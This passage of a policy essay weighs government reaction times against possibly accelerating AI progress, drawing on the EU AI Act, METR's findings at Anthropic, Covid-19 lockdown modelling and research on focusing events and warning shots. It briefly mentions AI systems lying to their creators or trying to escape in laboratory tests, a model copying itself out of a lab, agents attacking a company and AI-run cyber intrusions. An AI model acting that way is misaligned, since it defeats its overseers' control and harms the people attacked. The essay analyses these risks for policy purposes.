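No one has shown how any of these measures relates to the point of no return. The five doublings in the example are a guess, and the true number could be much larger or smaller.

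### How long laws take

The European Union's AI Act shows how long ordinary lawmaking can take. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement nearly 32 months later, in December 2023. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and negotiators had to settle rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had not covered. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later, and the Commission's powers to enforce them with fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

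That is 63 months from proposal to enforcement. The unprepared government in the example takes only 21 months for the same stages. Even if AI capability doubled only every seven months, it would grow about 500-fold in 63 months.

Other parts of the Act will take longer still. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. The EU postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A government can therefore pass a law and still be years from putting it into effect.

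Legislators can move much faster in an emergency. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. The final bill had been before Congress for three days. It was obvious that an attack had happened, and the Justice Department had sought some of the powers for years.

The PATRIOT Act was also quick to implement, since it mostly gave new powers to existing agencies. The Department of Homeland Security took far longer to set up, even though it was largely a merger of existing offices. It took over most of its component agencies in March 2003, almost 18 months after the September 11 attacks. An emergency law on AI could pass as quickly as the PATRIOT Act but take as long to implement as the new department took to set up, because few governments have inspectors who could tell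 what a large data centre is computing.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The example also assumes a steady doubling time. The main reason to doubt this is that AI companies increasingly use AI to do their research. In September, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

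They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at research help build the next systems, which are better researchers still. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Their analysis focuses on software because a developer can use a better program almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

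Whether the loop of AI improving AI speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Each improvement adds researchers, but it also uses up the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and fades if *r* is below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. With the average values from that work, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with more than 40 at a steady pace. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

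If the same ratio applied in the example, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. With a first doubling of four months, five doublings would take about twelve and a half months instead of 20, and the prepared government's margin would shrink from eight months to about two weeks. With a first doubling of seven months, they would take about 22 months instead of 35, and the unprepared government would be late even on the slowest path in the table. This is only a rough guide to how much acceleration could matter, because it applies a ratio for software quality to an unspecified measure of capability.

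Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed. The 90 per cent intervals for *r* include values below 1 in two of the three fields. The historical data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, and some of the progress that the estimates credit to better software may have depended on that growth. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, and a shortage could prevent an explosion if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Some research tasks may resist automation. A training run can take three months or more, which limits how quickly new generations of models can appear unless developers can keep improving a model after training. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

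Acceleration would shorten the time available to governments much more than the time they need to react. In the paper's example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject it into one person at a time. Defences against cyberattacks are mostly software and might keep pace. Laws, institutions and physical safeguards can take years to establish, and the paper warns that they would come too late if work on them began only after dangerous capabilities existed. It recommends that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

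They also give reasons why there might be more time. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and the need for physical experiments and supply chains could delay the development and use of whatever AI invents.

### Evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that this kind of acceleration has begun is METR's investigation at Anthropic. Since October 2025 the company's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though they consider that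 number very uncertain.

The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the pace surprises specialists, it will probably surprise governments too.

There are reasons to discount the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth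 in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding need not contradict METR's, because METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

If the whole industry doubled its speed, a doubling time of four months would fall to two, and neither government in the example would react in time. Publicly released models don't show such a change. METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, which is longer than the 2.9 months (89 days) it reported in January for the period since 2024, though its tasks had changed in between. thezvi points out that the acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included, so a government that watches only public releases could think it has more time than it does.

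After the report came out, forecaster Eli Lifland said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*. He did not give a probability. If he is right, the prepared government in the example would finish on the last possible day at best.

### When slowness removes the alarm

So far a slower takeoff has looked better in every respect, because it lengthens the window. But it can also lengthen the reaction time.

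A slow takeoff may never present anyone with a single decision, tied to a date, about whether to go ahead. The first nuclear test in 1945 did, and physicists calculated beforehand whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Suppose AI capability doubles every seven months and developers release a new model every two. Over 35 months they would release 17 models, each about 22 per cent more capable than the one before. If an official asked each time whether the new model was much more dangerous than the last, the answer could reasonably be "no" 17 times, while capability grew roughly thirtyfold. People would also get used to each model before the next one came.

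The unprepared government has 11 months to spare on this path. If no single event prompts it to act, and recognition takes 15 months instead of three, its reaction time rises to 36 months and it is a month late. The same government can succeed on a faster path if a frightening incident at the start speeds up its response. If capability doubles every four months, but the incident cuts recognition, agreement and enactment to a month each, the government needs only 12 months, including nine for implementation, and has eight to spare.

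This is a poor reason to want a fast takeoff. The incident may never come, or may come too late, and a frightened government still has to implement its law. If capability doubles in less than 1.8 months, the nine months of implementation alone are longer than the window.

A better solution is for governments to agree in advance that a particular result, such as AI doubling the pace of AI research, will trigger particular measures. This would give them a clear moment to act without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic has a similar early-warning threshold, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has crossed it. Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, based on her reading of METR's report and the company's policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Most of the evidence that would help an outsider judge whether she is right is still redacted.

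## What Covid-19 shows about late reactions

Covid-19 spread exponentially, and most Western governments reacted late but strongly. Scientists had warned for years that such a pandemic was likely. When it came, governments did little for about two months and then closed schools, shops and borders within a few weeks. Epidemiologists can estimate how much harm the delay did because they could measure how fast infections doubled, but nobody can yet make such an estimate for a delay in dealing with AI.

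### January to March 2020

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, announced a cluster of pneumonia cases. China sealed off the city on 23 January, and a week later the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. By then any government could see that a new virus was spreading between people and that China considered it serious enough to confine 11 million people.

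The UK made little use of the warning. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* (2025) calls February 2020 "a lost month". The governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that up to 80 per cent of the population could catch the virus in a reasonable worst case. They did not know how far it had already spread, because few people could get a test. According to the inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared made the situation worse.

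Experts also took time to agree. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson (2023) says that an estimate of the virus's fatality rate was published on 11 February, but that there was no official consensus until after 1 March. He puts the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that pace, the 19 days between those dates allow about five doublings, as many as in the entire window of the previous section's example.

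In March 2020 the British government moved quickly. The first death in England came on 5 March. On 12 March the government told people with a fever or a persistent cough to isolate themselves, on 16 March it advised everyone to keep their distance, and on 23 March it ordered people to stay at home. Italy had locked down two weeks earlier. The United States, which found its first case on 20 January, brought in most of its controls from mid-March.

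The measures were extraordinarily strong. Christopher Hood, in *John Gaus Award Essay 2021*, compares them to "a powerful shove" rather than the gentle nudges that had been fashionable in public policy. Governments closed businesses and places of worship and told people whom they could meet. During lockdowns in France, people had to fill out a form before walking the dog. Britain spent about $100 billion over two years on the wages of people who could not work.

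### What a week of delay cost

*Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) simulated the epidemic in each of England's seven health-service regions. In the model, people pass from susceptible to exposed to infectious, and some of them go to hospital or die. The researchers fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, swab tests and antibodies in donated blood, then changed the date of the response and ran the model again.

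| Start of the response | Deaths in England to 1 July 2020 | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| As it happened | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

Each week of delay adds more deaths than the one before. In this model, Britain's one-week delay caused about 23,000 deaths, and a second week would have caused about 84,000 more.

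Hallett's inquiry used the figure of 23,000 and concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. It also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), it was already too late to avoid a lockdown when ministers first considered one. The pandemic therefore had several points of no return. The British government acted too late to contain the virus with milder restrictions, but still in time to prevent many more deaths.

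A second model of England, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives a larger effect. If the measures had started a week earlier, there would have been 74 per cent fewer confirmed cases by 1 June and about 34,000 fewer deaths, and the full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (2020), Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated how many deaths earlier action would have prevented. They used reported cases, deaths and data on people's movements to estimate how quickly the virus spread in each of 3,142 counties after 15 March. They then simulated the epidemic with the same sequence of transmission rates starting one or two weeks earlier. In the first version of the study, before peer review, they estimated that a one-week shift would have prevented 54 per cent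 of the deaths reported by 3 May, or about 35,000, and a two-week shift 89 per cent.

### How far to trust the models

These models agree partly because they use the same arithmetic. If cases double every 3.7 days, they multiply by 3.7 in a week, so responding a week earlier prevents about 73 per cent of them. An earlier response would therefore almost certainly have saved lives, but the number is much less certain. Knock and colleagues' interval for lives saved runs from 10,000 to 33,000.

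The inquiry's executive summary left out this uncertainty and claimed that modelling had "established" the lower death toll. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in February 2026 in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. It also pointed out that the model had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding on timing, which he said rested on all the evidence. The correction about the voluntary measures makes the estimate more useful for studying reaction time, because it means the estimate covers the deaths caused by a week's delay in the whole response.

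It is harder to know whether people would have obeyed restrictions a week earlier. Pei and colleagues warned that the public might comply less if it was less aware of the risk. People in England may have stayed at home on 23 March partly because they had seen what was happening in Italian hospitals. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins said that the American study lumped all the measures together and that its results applied mainly to densely populated cities.

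An earlier lockdown might also have only delayed some of the deaths. Knock and colleagues counted deaths only until 1 July, and noted that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier. But delaying infections would still have helped somewhat, since vaccination began in December.

Differences between English regions give the models some support. London's epidemic started about two weeks before most of the country's, so the same lockdown came at a later stage there. London had an estimated 96 deaths per 100,000 people in the first wave, compared with 86 nationally, even though its population was younger and fewer people lived in care homes. The uncertainty intervals around these estimates overlap, and crowding may explain part of the gap.

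### Krakovna's three missed chances

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that the pandemic gave the world's institutions chances to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem, and that most institutions missed all three. She drew a pessimistic lesson for a slow AI takeoff, which people often consider safer because it gives society the same chances.

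Governments had a chance to learn from earlier epidemics such as SARS, a related coronavirus that killed almost 800 people in 2003. Some did, but Covid-19 behaved differently. In particular, people without symptoms could pass it on. A more general AI might likewise differ from earlier systems in ways that make the precautions that worked on them ineffective.

Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. Krakovna considered this an especially bad sign, because the precautions were cheap and the risk was widely recognised. The risk from general AI is less tangible and less well understood.

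People were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu" in March 2020, so governments had to act before there was a consensus and risk seeming to overreact, while those who played down the danger seemed prudent. Krakovna expected the same with AI. If people keep deciding that each new system is not *real* AI, they may not agree that the danger is serious until it is too late. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

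The inquiry's findings support her point about warning signs, since British ministers knew the worst case and still waited. The findings also offer a better test of whether governments learn than the comparison with SARS does. In autumn 2020 the same governments faced the same virus with better data and more tests, and most of them were late again. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but didn't bring in a two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. England didn't impose a short lockdown in September or early October, and had to impose a longer one in November. When the more transmissible Alpha variant spread that winter, all four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas until infections reached a critical level. Only Scotland had acted quickly in the autumn, with strict local measures, and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that season.

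By 2021 all four governments had learned enough to delay reopening when the Delta variant appeared, so that more people could get vaccinated first. Krakovna returned to her argument after the Omicron variant appeared, and thought governments had generally responded to Omicron faster than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that governments improve with practice, at least with dangers they have met before, and that smaller AI disasters might teach them to respond to larger ones. But Britain took two or three waves to learn, and governments may not get a second attempt after some AI failures.

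### Months or years

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the response to Covid-19 could have been better but doubted that the response to AI would follow the same pattern. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. He thought this was too slow for a virus but more than fast enough for a slow takeoff, in which governments would have years to respond. He added that AI might never put governments into the crisis mode that made them hurry in 2020, and that their actions might not address the gravest risks.

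He also thought AI would be easier to prepare for. He expected the effects of misaligned AI to get much worse as systems became more powerful, but the causes to stay mostly the same, so researchers could study them in weaker systems and prevent the disaster altogether. With pandemics, people can at best make outbreaks rarer and limit the damage. Shah first argued that governments had stumbled in 2020 because so many of the problems were new, but he withdrew that excuse after another participant pointed out that they had failed at familiar ones too. Krakovna replied that anyone could have foreseen a shortage of protective equipment. She also thought governments could do more to prevent pandemics, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer.

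Shah's point about time depends on what prompts a government to act. A virus that doubles every four days doubles about 15 times in two months. If AI capability doubles every four months, 15 doublings take five years, about as long as the EU took to go from proposing its AI Act to being able to enforce it. But if governments wait until a danger reaches a certain size, slower growth just means they start later.

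Slow growth does help governments a great deal once they have started to react, though. Britain went from its first advice to a full lockdown in 11 days, enough time for the virus to double almost three times. With a doubling time of four months, a parliament could spend a year on a law and face about as many doublings. Shah is therefore probably right about the time governments need to agree and legislate, but the pandemic gives little reason to think that they will recognise the danger early.

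Matthew Barnett, whose case for expecting regulation appeared earlier, thought the pandemic was more like a *fast* takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly in early 2020, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would be doing much of the world's work before things got out of control. He expected AI's effects to be as obvious as those of cars.

Krakovna agreed that epidemics do not get steadily worse the way AI gets more capable, and she was not very confident in the comparison. But she thought that what governments did in 2020, once the threat was apparent, was similar to how they would respond to a takeoff lasting months. She considered their readiness *before* 2020 a better guide to a slow takeoff, because they had had years of warnings and several smaller epidemics, including swine flu and Ebola.

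This distinction answers most of Barnett's objection. It also means that the best evidence for Krakovna's view is the lack of plans and equipment at the start of 2020, rather than the delay that March, which gets most of the attention. Hallett's first report had already found Britain ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency.

Krakovna also doubted that obvious effects of AI would lead people to expect more dangerous ones. If everyone had a household robot, some people would take its risks more seriously, but others would point out that their robot had never tried to take over the world.

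### Did SARS make the difference?

Some countries did much better than Britain, and many of them had experience of SARS. Taiwan, one of the places SARS had hit hardest, started checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 in 2020. South Korea had largely escaped SARS, but another coronavirus, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015. The country had approved a Covid-19 test by early February 2020.

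Past epidemics do not fully explain which governments reacted early. SARS had killed more than 40 people in Canada, yet Canada closed its borders to most foreigners in mid-March, at about the same time as other Western countries. China had suffered more from SARS than any other country, and police in Wuhan still reprimanded a doctor in early January for warning his colleagues about the new disease.

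New Zealand had no SARS outbreak, but it held its deaths from Covid-19 to 25 in 2020. It went into lockdown two days after Britain, but its epidemic had started later, and nobody there had died by the time it locked down, when Britain already had hundreds of deaths. New Zealand had been able to watch what happened elsewhere, and as an island country it could close its borders easily.

Experience of SARS probably helped, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for an early reaction. In a later online discussion among people who work on AI risk, one participant listed other factors that seemed to matter: a well-informed adviser close by when politicians start to panic, public trust in institutions, technological capacity, and a government's ability to do many things at short notice. None of these requires a precedent, and he thought AI advisers could do better than the advisers of 2020.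 Another participant suspected that the successes mostly came from advantages that governments will not have with AI, in which case the differences between countries give little reason to expect a timely reaction to it.

If a serious AI accident in one country did not spread, it could still alarm other countries before they had one of their own, as outbreaks abroad alarmed New Zealand. New Zealand also protected its own people while the virus spread elsewhere, but a careful country may not be able to do the same with AI, because a system that escaped control in one country could harm people everywhere.

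### Preparation since the pandemic

Covid-19 had already killed millions of people when the Omicron variant arrived, yet Hallett found that Britain's governments had no detailed contingency plans for a variant that could overcome immunity. They had repeatedly identified such a variant as the biggest strategic risk. Omicron turned out to be less severe, but more than 30,000 people in the UK still died with Covid-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

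Longer-term reform has been slow. Hallett published her 19 recommendations on political decision-making in November 2025, and the UK Government (2026) responded on 25 March 2026, six years after the first lockdown began. The inquiry does not expect to publish its last report until 2027. Reform on this timetable could last through an entire slow takeoff. Another problem is that voters rarely reward preparation.

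The United States has since acted on gain-of-function research, which Nate Soares had used as his test case. Krakovna had also seen governments ignore a warning about it. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in certain foreign countries, and a pause at home until officials wrote stricter rules. The order fell far short of a global ban, but it suggests that Soares may have judged the issue too early in 2022.

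### What carries over to AI

During Covid-19, governments accepted huge economic losses within weeks, with general public support. This is strong evidence against the idea that they will never accept such losses to avert a danger. But the deaths were plain to see and the measures were supposed to be temporary, so Covid-19 is weaker evidence that governments would accept a lasting halt to a profitable technology, especially if rivals abroad carried on. However, Covid-19 never threatened the power of states, which in some cases grew. Governments might move faster against an AI system that did threaten it.

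Governments' failure to prepare before 2020 is the most worrying part of the comparison. Pandemics were a familiar danger, masks were cheap, and a virus cannot plan around the measures against it. Governments also had years to prepare, so the speed of the virus does not excuse them. If they did not prepare for a pandemic, they will probably not prepare for a loss of control over AI just because experts warn them.

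Delay is also likely to make the eventual measures harsher. Britain could perhaps have managed with mild restrictions in early March, but by the end of the month it needed a lockdown. If AI capability keeps growing while governments wait, licensing and inspections may no longer be enough, and governments may have to close data centres.

The pandemic doesn't show whether a late reaction to AI would work. Lockdowns reduced infections whenever governments imposed them, so a country that had waited too long could still save most of the people who would otherwise have died. But if an AI system had copied itself beyond its operators' reach or learned to anticipate their next move, there might be no measure left that worked.

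## Visibility of harm

By the end of March 2020, people in Britain could see without expert help that Covid-19 was dangerous. Thousands were ill, the epidemic had taken off within weeks, a laboratory test could identify the disease, and the daily figures suggested that much worse was coming. Most people would call this visible harm. These four features are separate, and harm caused by an AI system could have only some of them.

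People *feel* a harm if it disrupts their lives in ways they notice. A harm is *sudden* if it arrives within days or weeks. People *attribute* it to AI if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI caused it. A harm has *signal value* if people take it as a sign of worse to come.

Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly turns down thousands of mortgage applicants over six years. The applicants feel the harm, but it isn't sudden, and most blame the bank or themselves. Now suppose a model copies itself out of a developer's laboratory and engineers delete the copy within an hour. This incident is sudden and obviously involves AI, and a specialist would worry about what the next model might do. But nobody outside the company has felt any harm, and voters may never hear of it.

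### Why some accidents alarm people more than others

The term "signal value" comes from research on how people judge risks. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed this research in *Perception of risk* (1987). In one study, a group of American women voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings roughly followed the number of deaths per year, but the other two groups also considered factors besides deaths.

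To find out what else mattered, Slovic and his colleagues had people rate 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Two factors explained much of the pattern in their ratings. People *dread* a hazard if they feel unable to control it and think it could kill many people at once. A hazard is *unknown* if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by scientists or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both.

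These factors help explain why the public reaction to an accident is often out of proportion to the number of deaths. A train crash can kill dozens of people and change very little, because people understand trains. A minor reactor accident may have enormous consequences if people think it shows that the operators have lost control of the technology. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, yet Slovic thought no other accident in American history had been so costly to society, counting stricter regulation, idle reactors and public opposition.

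AI seems likely to score high on both factors. Even its developers understand it poorly. If Anyone Builds It contrasts AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the 1967 fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. This ought to increase the signal value of an AI accident, because nobody can honestly promise that the fault won't return. But the developer can still announce a fix, and few people outside the company could tell whether it had found the cause. Many people also use chatbots every day, unlike reactors, and this familiarity may reduce dread.

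Signal value also depends on who spreads the news. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) seeks to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause strong public concern. It argues that journalists, campaigners and officials can amplify or weaken a signal. The same AI accident could therefore cause alarm in one country and little interest in another.

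### Focusing events and creeping crises

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems often need "a little push" before people in government pay attention, and that a disaster can provide it. Political scientists call such a disaster a focusing event. *During Disaster* (2021) starts from Thomas Birkland's later, narrower definition, in which a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. The event causes harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm is concentrated on a particular place or group.

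An oil tanker that runs aground fits this definition well. An accident inside an AI company may not, because the company learns of it first and can choose when and how to describe it. By the time a minister hears of it, the company may be able to say it has solved the problem.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and the highly visible damage ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over who should pay for cleaning up spills. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island led to less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to an already highly polarised debate about nuclear power.

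Birkland's finding is compatible with Slovic's view that Three Mile Island was extraordinarily costly. Slovic counted costs to society as a whole, many of which came from regulators and local opponents, while Birkland studied what reached the political agenda. An accident can frighten people and make a technology expensive without Congress agreeing on anything. This matters for AI because a stolen model or a deceptive test result leaves nothing to photograph, and the debate may already be polarised when the accident happens.

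Organised groups also affect what happens after a harmful event. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the events he studied changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and that groups often tried to widen or contain the issue afterwards. A campaigner might call an AI accident proof that nobody can control these systems, while the developer calls it a configuration error. Birkland (2018) warns against assuming that an event makes the real problem clear and so leads to policies that address it. An event may only give advocates better material for arguments they were already making.

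Some dangers build up over years, so they never produce a focusing event that forces a decision. Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard call these creeping crises. A creeping crisis threatens something society values or depends on. Smaller incidents give visible warning of it, but attention comes and goes, and the authorities do too little.

The Groningen gas field in the Netherlands fits this description. Small earthquakes had occurred there since the early 1990s, and engineers had traced them to gas extraction. In August 2012 the strongest one so far damaged houses. A few months later the mining regulator warned of stronger earthquakes and advised the government to cut production as quickly as possible. Production instead rose in 2013, and regular extraction did not stop until October 2023. The gradual onset only partly explains the delay, because the gas was also worth a great deal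 of money.

People may also get used to warnings. If Anyone Builds It calls a version of this the "Lemoine effect", after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. When AI systems try a little harder to escape than they did last year, it won't be news, and neither will a slightly more competent attempt after that. In 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Both have since happened in laboratory tests, and most people reacted little.

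### Is an AI accident like an oil spill?

Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Schubert disagree about whether the public would forget an AI accident as quickly as an oil spill. They differ over the accident's signal value, or how strongly people would take it as a warning of further harm. In Hobbhahn's story, even an accident that causes billions of dollars in property damage stays in the news for only a few days, because the technology has changed but news audiences and their incentives have not. Schubert thinks AI accidents would alarm people far more.

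Slovic's research supports Schubert, because people take accidents with a new and poorly understood technology as stronger warnings of future harm. But *Exxon Valdez* complicates the comparison both men use, because an oil spill was a familiar kind of accident and it still led to a major law. Congress had argued over the issue for 14 years, so legislators did not have to start from nothing. Even if Hobbhahn is right that people would soon lose interest in an AI accident, he could therefore be wrong that nothing would come of it, because a government might act in the weeks when they still cared.

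To decide between them, researchers could compare AI accidents with other accidents that caused similar deaths and losses. If Hobbhahn is right, both kinds should stay in the news for about the same time, and the tenth AI accident should get less attention than the first. If Schubert is right, AI accidents should get more attention than the others, and each one should make people expect a worse one. Pollsters could test this by asking the same people, before and after an accident, how likely they think a much larger AI disaster is within five years. Asking whether people worry about AI in general would be less useful, since they may be thinking of their jobs or electricity bills.

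There is little evidence so far. Schubert was talking about real harm, so the muted response to laboratory tests, which hurt nobody, is only weak evidence against him. Governments' response to ChatGPT in 2023 seems to support him, because they reacted to a technology that had done very little damage. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 is a better test because it had a real victim, although nobody died.

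### Eight conditions for a warning shot

A 2026 analysis of warning shots, the source of the timing condition mentioned earlier, treats attention as only part of what an effective response requires. The researchers, who favour an immediate halt to advancing general AI capabilities, propose eight conditions that an event should meet to bring about such a response, and apply them to several kinds of event. The table covers two of these, a pandemic that somebody starts with the help of AI and an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power or water. The answers summarise the researchers' reasoning, except in the last row, which covers a condition they don't assess for each event because they think it depends little on which event occurs.

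| Condition | AI-assisted pandemic | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event could plausibly happen | Yes | Yes |
| Timely: it happens while effective prevention is still possible | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral: people notice it and it makes an impression | Yes | Yes, if it interrupts daily life |
| Sudden: the effects come within a short time | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks increase gradually |
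| Unexpected: it goes well beyond what people thought plausible | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed: people believe AI caused it | Probably not | Probably, but perhaps late |
| Backlash: it turns people against further AI development | Probably not | Probably not |
| Response available: a policy is ready and has well-placed supporters | For biosecurity | For cybersecurity |

The pandemic seems like the strongest possible warning because it could kill millions of people, but governments might spend the time they had left dealing with the disease while AI development continued. The researchers think such a pandemic is plausible because AI systems have already shown that they can enable more people to do dangerous work on pathogens. Companies' safeguards are imperfect, and nobody can reliably safeguard a model that anyone can download.

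A pandemic caused by a virus made with AI's help would fail as a warning mainly because it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where Covid-19 came from and where the 1918 influenza pandemic began. Even if they traced a new virus to a laboratory, they would have to show that AI had made a real difference to its creation, and the virus itself might contain no evidence of that.

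An AI company could search its records for the conversations that helped the attacker, but this could fail for several reasons. The company may have deleted the conversations, since it may keep them for long only if its software flags them as dangerous. Software that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the request. The attacker could have divided the work between several accounts and models. The company might prefer to hide what it found. A competent attacker would probably also have avoided a monitored service.

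The investigation would also take time. Leicht points out in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that pathogens spread much faster than information about their origin. Serious discussion of whether Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory began only long after the virus had spread around the world. If a commission took three years to find that AI had helped create a virus, most people would have stopped paying attention by then, and AI would have advanced a great deal.

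Even if a pandemic were quickly attributed to AI, people might not turn against the technology, because doctors and scientists would be using it to design vaccines and track the disease. The obvious response would be to prepare better for pandemics, which would be worth doing but would not restrain the development of more powerful AI.

People seem to react to attacks on infrastructure more when their own lives are disrupted than when the attack is technically skilled. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and collected a ransom of $4.4 million. They had reached only its billing systems, but the company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated, but it made little lasting impression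 outside the security profession.

AI agents have since done much of the work in real intrusions. In 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which an agent using its Claude Code software carried out most of the operation. There is also clear evidence that AI agents were involved in a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure is therefore plausible, though defenders may find and fix weaknesses first if AI companies give them early access to new models.

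Experts and film-makers have warned about cyberattacks for years, so the next one may not surprise people. The researchers think an attack would do so only if the damage was especially severe or the AI unexpectedly capable. At the time of the analysis, investigators had not confirmed whether AI played a part in a July 2026 attack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota.

They are fairly optimistic about attribution. In the Mexican case, the speed at which the attackers changed their code was a clear sign of AI. Leicht is more doubtful. He argues that an AI-assisted attack may look like the work of unusually good hackers, with better phishing messages and a larger network of hijacked computers. People notice the power cuts and ransom demands first, and only later, if at all, ask how the hackers managed them. Both could be right, since an investigator may find clear evidence of AI a month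 after the public has stopped following the story. Leicht recommends investing in faster ways to identify AI's role in a disaster, because the chance to pass a law comes when the harm occurs, even if its cause is not yet known.

The backlash might also target someone other than AI companies. If a hostile state attacked the power grid during an international crisis, people would be angry at that state. After an ordinary criminal attack, AI companies could argue, as Anthropic did in 2025, that defenders need the same capabilities. The researchers think this argument might become less persuasive if attacks continued and AI defences kept failing.

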